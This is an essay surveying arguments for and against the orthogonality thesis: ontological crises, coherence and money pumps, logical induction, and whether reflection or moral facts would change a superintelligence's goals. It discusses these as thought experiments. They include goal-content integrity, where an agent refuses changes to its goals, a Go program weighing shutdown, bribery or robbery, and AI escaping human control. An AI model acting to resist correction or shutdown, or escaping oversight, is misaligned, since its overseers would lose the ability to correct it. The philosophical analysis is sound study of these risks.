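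Exact ties may be rare, but other factors can also affect which map an agent chooses. De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are maps that no small adjustment can improve. An agent that ran the search only once might settle on one of the worse maps and end up with a different utility function. A more capable agent could run the search more often, so what it came to want would depend on both its capability and the random values from which each search began. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. An agent that measured disagreement differently might prefer another map.

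The implications for the orthogonality thesis depend on whether the old goal determines how to translate it into the agent's new concepts. If it does, only the wording has changed, as when a cook converts a recipe from ounces to grams. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. That agent would have a complete utility function from the start, and learning physics would only determine which part it applies.

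If the old goal can be translated into the new concepts in several ways, something other than intelligence has to settle which translation the agent adopts, such as a designer's rule, the agent's history or chance. This supports the influence claim, because the agent's growing intelligence made the translation necessary. But two equally intelligent agents with the same old goal could adopt different translations, which is evidence against the determination claim.

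Even if every agent used the same map, different goals would usually remain different. In the corridor, four of the new squares almost certainly correspond to the four old ones and inherit their utilities, so any two agents that disagreed about the old squares will disagree about the new ones. Goals merge only if nothing in the new ontology corresponds to the difference between them. An agent that wants ghosts to be happy and one that wants them to be miserable might both become indifferent on learning that there are no ghosts. The determination claim would be true only if better theories erased every difference between goals in this way.

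### Attempts to save the old goal

Bostrom says in a footnote, citing de Blanc, that an agent may change how it represents its goal to carry it over into a new ontology. He treats the goal itself as unchanged. Goal-content integrity gives the agent a reason to translate the goal faithfully, but no way to tell which translation is faithful. A paperclip maximizer can judge a proposed change of goal by counting paperclips. But the agent with the magnet can't compare its two translations this way, because its old utility function scores only heads and tails, and it doesn't know which state is which.

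Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default feel the same way about what it consists of. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, and whose scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members might conclude that the universe contains no real warmth, and despair. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead accept that warmth is this motion, and go on preferring summer to winter. Despair would make sense only if things had to be basic to physics to be valuable, and no discovery in physics implies that.

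The rule is harder to apply when the old concept was confused. If the species had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, it could keep valuing both or decide that only one had ever mattered. Its members might instead have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that caloric made warmth good. They could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, or return to their original feelings about warmth and attach them to moving particles. Yudkowsky finds the second option more appealing because their theory rested on a factual mistake. He is less sure about someone who believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her theory didn't rest on such a mistake, so she might reasonably keep it and adapt it to a world of atoms.

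Arbital presents the rule as advice about what agents should do, not as a prediction. Yudkowsky concedes that a member of the species who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who came to value moving particles. His argument for valuing moving particles appeals to human intuitions, which an AI might not share. The concession also weakens the claim that intelligence determines the utility function, because it allows two stable sets of values after the same discovery.

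Wentworth concludes that a person's values depend on latent variables, which are things in the person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe, such as trees or another person's happiness. Values don't depend only on observations, because people want others to be happy and not merely to look happy. An AI that ignored this difference might show someone pictures of possible worlds, ask for a ranking, and conclude that the person prefers genocides that go unreported. Values don't refer directly to particles either, since people had values before they knew about particles.

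Some latent variables correspond to patterns in the world. For example, examining one tree helps predict what others are like, and an alien with very different concepts could discover this too. If "tree" refers to that pattern, people who learn about cells have learned more about the same trees and can still want to protect them. "Ghost" probably refers to nothing. Someone who tended graves to please ghosts could respond to learning this by stopping or by continuing for the sake of the living, and the discovery doesn't determine which. *The Pointers Problem* leaves open what it means for a latent variable to correspond to something. Without an answer, an agent must either keep a model that predicts badly or adopt one in which its utility function may be undefined.

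### Concepts that survive

Mathematicians have since identified some concepts that any adequate new model must preserve. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that once the variable is known, observing one part gives no further information about the other. Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers if and only if each part of the world determines hers by itself. This is because Bob could use either part as his latent variable.

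Temperature comes close to meeting these conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from any sizeable chunk, and once it is known, examining one chunk provides almost no further information about a distant one. Any model that explains the connection between the chunks must therefore contain enough information to determine the temperature. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent could adopt such a model and still know which states it wanted.

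The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

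But such concepts don't always exist, and the theorem's guarantee holds only if the old and new models agree about the relevant observations. If an agent gave up its old model because the model predicted badly, it can rely on the theorem only where the old model was right. Goals about temperature should therefore survive better than goals about caloric.

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has a more general theory, condensation, for models with many concepts that each explain some of the observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that two agents' concepts match perfectly only if, among other conditions, each latent variable can be determined from any one of the observations it contributes to. Otherwise, information from one concept may be mixed with information from neighbouring concepts, and the match is only approximate.

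There is some evidence that concepts converge in practice. Eisenstat (2026), in *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, reports that different neural networks come to represent the world in ways that partly match each other and the concepts people use. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down what the words might mean. Convergence makes a goal easier to translate, which weakens the third premise of Taylor's argument.

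### From shared concepts to shared preferences

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, thinks better concepts might also lead intelligent agents to the same values. He observes that some utility functions do not correspond to anything in the physics of our universe, so a mind with one of them could never achieve its aims. He accepts that defenders of orthogonality know this, but complains that people have neglected to ask which minds remain once these are excluded.

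His main argument starts from the claim that people survive changes in their picture of the world because they have no single, fixed utility function. A person getting coffee in the morning weighs things differently than they do in the evening, and people also imagine other people's perspectives and absorb parts of them. He thinks that when someone discovers something disturbing, these different versions of the person all work on it. Some cope better than others, they merge again, and the person ends up with slightly different values.

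Gillis argues that if this is the only way through an ontological crisis, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. Its values could then move towards a "global attractor", a set of values towards which minds drift from many starting points. One candidate is a drive to keep as many options open as possible. He concludes that an AI rigidly committed to making paperclips could not do the radical science needed to understand people or exploit an unexpected discovery, so people would probably notice the AI in time to destroy it. In his view, a paperclip maximizer that became dangerous would first have drifted towards some other goal.

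The argument depends heavily on that "if". De Blanc's agent resolves its small crisis with a fixed procedure, without merging perspectives. A paperclip maximizer that replaced Newton's physics with quantum mechanics would still find its steel wire in the same places. Gillis gave solving protein folding as one example of pioneering science. AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of proteins very well, although it has no goals about the outside world that could drift. Designing a whole research programme may be different, but his essay doesn't show that it is.

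Minds whose values can change won't necessarily converge on the same values, and Gillis leaves open whether universal attractors exist. If a mind's new values come from merging the perspectives it happens to contain, minds with different perspectives should end up with different values. Intelligence would then influence a mind's values without determining them.

Agents that share concepts can still have different goals. Two people in an office may agree about what temperature is and what the thermometer reads, while one wants 18 degrees and the other wants 24. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about probabilities and latent variables, and they don't restrict utilities. If Alice and Bob share a numerical latent variable Λ, Alice's utility function could be Λ and Bob's could be −Λ, so they would want opposite things.

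Taylor has a subtler argument from description length. A goal takes less information to specify if it reuses concepts the agent already needs for thinking. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a goal that needs 20 extra bits in one ontology becomes about a million times less likely. Shared concepts could therefore make intelligent agents more likely to have certain goals, which would count against the statistical version of the orthogonality thesis. But this would not lead them all to one goal, because a goal and its opposite take almost the same information to specify.

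It is less clear that this refutes the strong version. People who made paperclips for the aliens' money would also need the concept of a paperclip, so this difficulty is not unique to an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. But if a new theory made it unclear what counts as a paperclip, the people could ask the aliens what they would pay for, whereas the paperclip maximizer would have to decide for itself. Taylor expects such decisions to depend partly on the agent's starting assumptions and partly on its later reflection. If making these decisions took serious effort, that would be an extra difficulty of having the goal, which the strong version denies. An agent that adopted the first workable definition would need hardly any effort.

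## Whether becoming more coherent changes what an agent wants

An agent's preferences can conflict with one another, so it may have to revise them even if its concepts stay the same. Taylor argues that intelligent agents face pressure to remove such conflicts, and that their values change as they do so.

### What coherence requires

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard conditions for coherent preferences between lotteries.

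- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the odds of A are good enough, and worse than B when they are bad enough.

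Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how preferences yield utilities. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. A traveller with the opposite tastes could be just as coherent.

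### A circle and its repairs

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it will lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

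An academic who knew the dean's plan could escape it. He would foresee that if he accepted B, he would then pay to swap it for A, which he likes less than C, so he would stop at C.

In a version by Gustafsson, foresight doesn't help. The academic has contract A, and the dean begins by asking for $20 to leave him alone. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dean will offer him C. The academic knows that he would accept C at the last stage, so at the stage before he would take B, which he prefers to C. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him with B. He would rather have A and be $20 poorer, so he pays to keep a contract he already had.

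To escape for good, he has to give up at least one of his three preferences. Reversing any one of them is enough.

| Preference reversed | New order, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each repair puts a different contract first, and all three are equally coherent. The academic might give up whichever preference is weakest. If he would pay $300 to have A instead of B, $200 for B instead of C, but only $50 for C instead of A, he would probably drop the last preference and become a full professor. A colleague with the same circular preferences in different strengths might end up as an assistant professor.

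As the number of outcomes grows, coherence rules out a larger share of the possible preference patterns, but the number of coherent rankings also grows. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so there are 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion, ways to prefer one member of every pair. Only 3,628,800 of these are rankings with no circular preferences. Coherence rules out all but about one pattern in ten million, but any of the ten outcomes can still be ranked first.

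### Taylor's argument from coherence

Taylor argues that exactly maximizing expected utility in a complex world takes more computation than any real agent has, so she expects agents of low intelligence to have preferences that are far from coherent. She expects highly intelligent agents to come close to coherence, because of arguments like the money pump. This link between intelligence and coherent values contradicts strong orthogonality. She doubts even weak orthogonality, since incoherent values would limit how intelligent an agent could be.

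The claim about weak agents fails to distinguish having a coherent goal from pursuing it coherently. A very simple program can rank outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and this ranking is complete and transitive. But the program doesn't have the computing power to work out which plan leads to the most paperclips, so its choices between plans may be intransitive. This inconsistency comes from its planner, not its utility function. Taylor's claim is more plausible for agents like humans, who may have no utility function separate from their planning.

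Even then, coherence may not rise steadily with intelligence. The philosopher Adam Bales cites observations that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the conditions for coherence. This may be because a creature that notices fewer differences between things has fewer preferences to reconcile.

The claim about highly intelligent agents is a problem for weak orthogonality only when goals are incoherent. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is coherent, so coherence gives a paperclip maximizer no reason to want anything else. More generally, if an agent with utility function U meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so does an agent with −U. Coherence constrains the form of a utility function but not its content, so it doesn't support the claim that intelligence determines the utility function.

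The academic's case gives the influence claim some support, because his preferences must change and what they become depends on where he started. But he had no utility function over the three contracts before the repair, since no set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. It would therefore be more accurate to say that he acquired a utility function than that intelligence changed an existing one.

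Coherence somewhat limits what an agent can want if it includes a rule about which differences the agent may care about. Without such a rule, the academic could insist that keeping a contract he paid to keep is a different outcome from keeping the same contract for free, and a utility function over whole histories would then fit anything he did. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. These preferences are not circular if it is rational to care about cowardice, because staying at home instead of mountaineering is then a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

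Such a rule limits what a rational agent may want. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include one, so the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays can count as intelligent. A critic would have to show that agents who are good at planning also obey the rule.

### How strong the pressure is

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the pressure toward coherence is enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley checked the theorems they usually cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they rely on further assumptions that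 may be false.

His main target is completeness. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. This is a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. A trader could offer her the album for the egg and the dollar, and then offer her the egg alone for the album. If she accepted both offers, she would have lost a dollar for nothing.

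Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone. He proves that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

Gustafsson rejects this kind of escape because he thinks whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that remain, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Thornley answers that he is asking what advanced machines will do, and that they could easily follow a policy that takes their past choices into account. This is a good answer for the purpose of prediction.

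One reader replied to Thornley with a short proof that an agent cannot have circular preferences if nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Continuity is also hard to defend with money pumps, because an agent that violates it may pay a penny to remove even the tiniest risk of some outcome, but it doesn't pay for something it could have kept for free.

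Intelligence might therefore remove circles from an agent's preferences and leave gaps. Many philosophers think this would be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions. The woman with the album could do so in five ways, by ranking it above both versions of the egg, below both, between them, or level with either one. If she never does, she has no single utility function for her intelligence to determine.

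Bales argues that even where money pumps exist, advanced AI may not bother to become immune to them. An exploiter would need to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Immunity would not protect the AI from fraud or force, and the AI might do better to spend the effort learning about the stock market. Company boards survive fierce competition even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

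An AI with circular preferences might also object to having the circularity removed. Suppose that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor that will prefer A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the present AI considers a bad trade. Bales concludes that advanced AI will probably move closer to maximizing expected utility than it otherwise would, but not necessarily very close.

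Bostrom had made a similar point about beliefs. A bookmaker can arrange bets that guarantee a loss for anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. But agents who expect no such bookmaker, or who refuse to bet, risk little by being somewhat incoherent and may save mental effort. The same reasoning applies to preferences.

However, circular preferences can also harm an agent that no one is exploiting. A factory manager who prefers making paperclips to staples, staples to nails and nails to paperclips may keep paying to refit the machines and never make anything. The pressure to become coherent should therefore be strong on preferences that an agent often acts on and weak on those it rarely uses. This is consistent with Gustafsson's argument, which is that circular preferences are irrational, not that they are likely to do harm.

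### Logical induction

Taylor's next argument concerns agents that change their minds by thinking, without any new evidence about the world. Ordinary probability theory cannot model such agents. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, and the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of the digit as it is of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed a theory of reasoners that are unsure about mathematics but learn.

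"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices, while a theorem prover slowly determines which sentences are true. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that computes its trades efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make 20 cents on every swing, so a logical inductor's prices must settle. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

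The axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences, so the theorem prover never settles them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the price of such a sentence also converges, but to a value strictly between $0 and $1. Taylor points out that this value could be any probability, which she takes as evidence against diagonality. But the prices still change as the reasoner thinks, because they have to be consistent with one another, so she counts logical induction as support for obliqueness.

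She applies this to values by imagining that symbols for utility are added to the reasoner's language. Suppose that the sentences "A has more utility than B", "B has more utility than C" and "C has more utility than A" each cost 70 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $2.10. At most two of the sentences can be true, so the trader will owe at most $2 and make at least 10 cents. The total price must then fall to $2 or less. The prices could end at 90, 90 and 20 cents, or at 20, 90 and 90, so trading removes the circular preferences without determining which of the three the reasoner ends up rejecting.

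Whether the reasoner's values have changed depends on what the axioms imply about utility. If they define utility as the number of paperclips, a change in these prices is a change in the reasoner's beliefs about which outcome contains more paperclips, and its goal stays the same. If the axioms leave utility undefined, there is no fact about utility for the reasoner to discover. The final prices then depend on details such as which traders had the most money, so it is fair to say that thinking has shaped the reasoner's goal.

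Taylor's argument thus works for agents whose goals are not fully defined, which may include people, but it doesn't show that every agent must have partly undefined goals. It is also an argument by analogy. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't make decisions and uses its resources inefficiently. Taylor says a Bayesian system with the same properties would make it more plausible that designers could fix the value-like part in advance. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a Bayesian interpretation of logical induction but didn't find one.

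### Symmetries that thinkers notice

Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice symmetries and connections between things they value, and adjust their values to fit. One of her examples is a thought experiment about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Many people think the torture is worse. But they may also think that one person's suffering is better than a thousand people each suffering very slightly less. Repeating that comparison enough times leads from the torture to the specks, and transitivity then implies that the specks are worse, so anyone who keeps all of these judgements has circular preferences.

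Taylor's other examples include the view that an exact copy of a person would be the same person even if it consisted of different atoms, and the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. She doesn't defend these views, but says that people who have thought more about the issues are more likely to accept them. She offers no figures, and the pattern may arise because people who enjoy such arguments both think about them more and accept strange conclusions more readily. Philosophers who have spent years on the Repugnant Conclusion still disagree about it.

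Some of these changes may be new beliefs about a fixed goal. Taylor mentions the argument that people are far too cautious about bets. Suppose a woman refuses a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100, however rich she is. If she is maximizing expected utility and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last, her refusal implies that the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh with every $210 she gains. Once she was $21,000 richer, a dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to her. On realizing this, she might start accepting the bet. Her goal may have been a comfortable life all along, and she has learned that refusing was a poor way to pursue it.

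Bostrom distinguishes changes in people's beliefs about their final goals from changes in the goals themselves. He gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake later but not particularly valuing it yet. He also allows that people may change some of their final goals to make them more consistent.

Treating a change in preferences as a new belief works only if the agent's earlier values already determined the right answer. Two copies of a person who is undecided about the dust specks could hear the same argument from different starting points. One starts from the torture, accepts every step and concludes that the specks are worse. The other starts from the specks and rejects one of the steps. Both now have coherent preferences and know the same facts. If nothing in the person's original values made one answer correct, neither copy discovered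 what they had wanted all along. Defining the person's real goal as whatever they would endorse after reflection doesn't pick out a single goal if reflection can lead to either answer. Taylor is right that such a change is hard to describe as learning about constant values. The change supports the influence claim and counts against the determination claim, because the same person thinking equally well could have ended up with either view.

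In a comment on Taylor's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned how much practical difference her conclusion makes. He wrote that AI alignment matters as much as ever, as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and people hold, or should hold, only some of those values. He thought this put her much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land, whose view implies that alignment doesn't matter and that people should simply increase intelligence. He wondered whether she meant, more drastically, that people's real values are the ones they have now, before further reflection, and that perhaps no superintelligence could share them. If so, people would have to choose between alignment and superintelligence.

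## Whether reflection leads an intelligent agent to better goals

Coherence gives a paperclip maximizer no reason to change its goal. But people sometimes give up a coherent goal because they decide it isn't worth pursuing. One might expect a machine that surpasses people at every kind of thinking to do the same.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this expectation into an argument. They begin with what they take to be the standard case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity:

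1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon examine the argument that AI is an existential risk because it may become superintelligent and escape human control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind people have, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. Because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion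 doesn't follow. General intelligence may include instrumental intelligence, but the argument would still fail, because the orthogonality thesis would then apply to only part of a superintelligence's intelligence.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. They find the second premise implausible if both are about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could do this. A defender of orthogonality would have to explain why an agent with more general intelligence than people could not.

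If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is in doubt. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any human but endangers nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to take into account, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with the commander of an army, who must keep working out which goals matter as the battle changes. They ask why a program that can widen its frame so far would not also consider whether winning at Go is important.

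The comparison with the commander suggests that an agent can widen its frame a long way and keep the same final goal. She may give up a battle to win the war without ever asking whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, the program's reasoning about bribery and being turned off is about how to win at Go. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess. This does involve a different end, but the adult already cared about the child's enjoyment.

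### Able to revise a goal, but with no reason to

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but does not, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any thinking that people can. He rejects the last because a goal, in AI research, is whatever the system acts towards. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and bases his case on the third possibility.

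An agent has to judge a new goal by the goal it already has, like the paperclip maximizer that someone offered to turn into a staple maximizer. So an agent with utility function U<sub>1</sub> has a reason to adopt U<sub>2</sub> only if

E[U<sub>1</sub> | it adopts U<sub>2</sub>] > E[U<sub>1</sub> | it keeps U<sub>1</sub>]

where E is the expected value. A paperclip maximizer may know that switching to preserving ecosystems would save every rainforest on Earth, but rainforests do not appear in U<sub>1</sub>.

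This is the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, which is usually illustrated with Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses because taking it would lead him to murder people, and he currently wants nobody to be murdered. It doesn't matter to him that he would be happy with his new goal afterwards. Dung, a philosopher who defends orthogonality, gives a more everyday example. A footballer who wants her team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, since she might then change sides.

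Gandhi may also refuse because he believes murder is wrong. In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a co-author accepted that such a belief might give an agent a reason to keep its goals. But he pointed out that a general argument for goal preservation can't rely on this, because the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts. A paperclip maximizer that only compares numbers of paperclips doesn't need that assumption.

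Müller and Cannon complain that writers on AI risk imagine a Go program that can have some thoughts but not others. It can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently not "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". Häggström answers that the program could consider the second thought and dismiss it. If "utility" means the number of games the program wins, the thought is false, and more intelligent agents are less likely to believe false things. If it means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program could see that the thought is true and not care.

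The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize that ecosystems matter more by some deeper standard. Häggström replied that if it switched for this reason, its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips, but must have been to make them until something worthier came along. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal like simply maximizing paperclips, which is part of what his critics deny. But it does show that a critic who appeals to an agent's ability to reflect on its goals must also explain where the deeper standard comes from and why the agent would apply it.

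People seem to be a counterexample, because they do change their final goals. Dung offers two replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The first is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is unconvincing, because people also care about friends, countries and religions for their own sake, and they do reconsider these. The second is that people and AI systems are very different, and something other than reasoning may determine an AI's goals.

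Häggström suggests that people may revise their goals because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out various goals and are easily influenced by others. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another one. Someone who gives up a career to look after a parent, for example, probably already cared about both. An AI with many vague, conflicting goals might revise them in the same way, and its new goals would depend on its earlier ones. An AI with one precise goal would have no such conflict to resolve.

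### What a broad definition can settle

Müller and Cannon are free to use a broader definition of intelligence than Bostrom's. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept because calling behaviour intelligent both describes and evaluates it, as calling a person healthy does. Definitions of human-level AI therefore involve choices about what is valuable. For example, OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives less importance to other kinds of work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make such choices openly, though they don't consider the choices themselves mistakes.

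If intelligence is defined broadly enough to include the ability to reason well about ethics, a superintelligence must have that ability, but it could still fail to act on its conclusions. Defining intelligence to include having good goals rules out a superintelligence with bad ones, but only because a machine with bad goals would not count as intelligent.

On the second definition, a machine that plans superbly but turns people into paperclips is not intelligent. As with Yudkowsky's machine that builds structures around stars, calling it unintelligent doesn't make it any less powerful. To refute the orthogonality thesis, the critic would have to show that nobody could build such a machine, because planning that well requires good goals.

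Müller and Cannon hint at such a claim when they say that superintelligent planning seems to require an understanding of people, their intentions and their ethical reflection. This is plausible, since a machine that didn't understand ethical reflection would often mispredict what people will do. But an agent can understand a motive without sharing it, as a historian can understand why medieval knights fought duels without wanting to fight one.

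### The argument from moral facts

Many critics think that reflection would lead an agent to better goals because some goals really are better than others. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay from 2023, gives a clear statement of this argument. If there are moral facts, something vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would then pursue pleasure. The argument has three steps:

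1. There are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, a view philosophers call moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts.
3. Discovering them would motivate the agent strongly enough to override its other goals.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but admits it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon.

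The first step is respectable but controversial. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of the philosophers who specialize in the foundations of ethics accepted moral realism or leaned towards it. The essay puts realism's probability at 85%, then raises it to 92.5% by adding half of the remaining 15%, on the grounds that if realism were false nothing would matter, so it would not be bad if everyone died. This is a mistake, because those grounds might be a reason to act as if realism were true, but they can't make it more likely, and the argument works only if realism is true.

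Müller and Cannon suggest that people who reject moral realism could not discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

For the second step, the essay argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to learn mathematics, and facts such as that there can't be married bachelors. If it can discover these truths, which are not about the physical world, it should be able to discover moral ones. One reader objected that mathematical reasoning starts from axioms. People long thought Euclid's axioms about parallel lines were the only possible ones, but mathematicians later found equally consistent geometries without them. An intelligent being that didn't start by assuming that suffering is bad might likewise arrive at a consistent but very different morality.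 A realist can reply that only one such system is correct, but the AI would then need a way to tell which, and skill at drawing conclusions from axioms doesn't provide one.

The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that the Nazis who held doctorates and professorships were mostly mediocre, and that their first-rate colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck, found Hitler's ideology contemptible. He counts Werner Heisenberg among the few exceptions. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals, because the Nazis persecuted many of the best scientists, including Albert Einstein, which gave them other reasons to oppose the regime. Another reader pointed out that knowledge can improve people's behaviour without changing their goals. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim suffer may stop because the child already cares about suffering,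 whereas a psychopath who learns the same thing may keep stealing.

The third step is the hardest to defend. It relies on Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. According to the essay, if he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is and would start caring about pain on Tuesdays, just as a fully rational paperclip maximizer would see that happiness is better than paperclips.

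But the man already cares about pain on every other day, and he cares about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives. Suppose he has a painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $10 to move it to Tuesday, even if it would hurt more then. On Tuesday morning he would pay another $10 to move it back. He would then be $20 poorer with the same appointment, much like the academic who traded contracts with the dean. He could avoid such losses by giving up his indifference, or by making appointments that he can't change. The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has no concern for happiness that it could extend, and its preferences do not change from one day to the next.

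The example also depends on what "fully rational" means. If a fully rational agent must care about the right things, then a fully rational AI would not be a paperclip maximizer, but a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might not be fully rational. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that, if moral realism is true, an AI that is "a genuine moral agent" will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This argument depends mostly on what counts as a genuine moral agent, because one could deny that any AI with other values is one.

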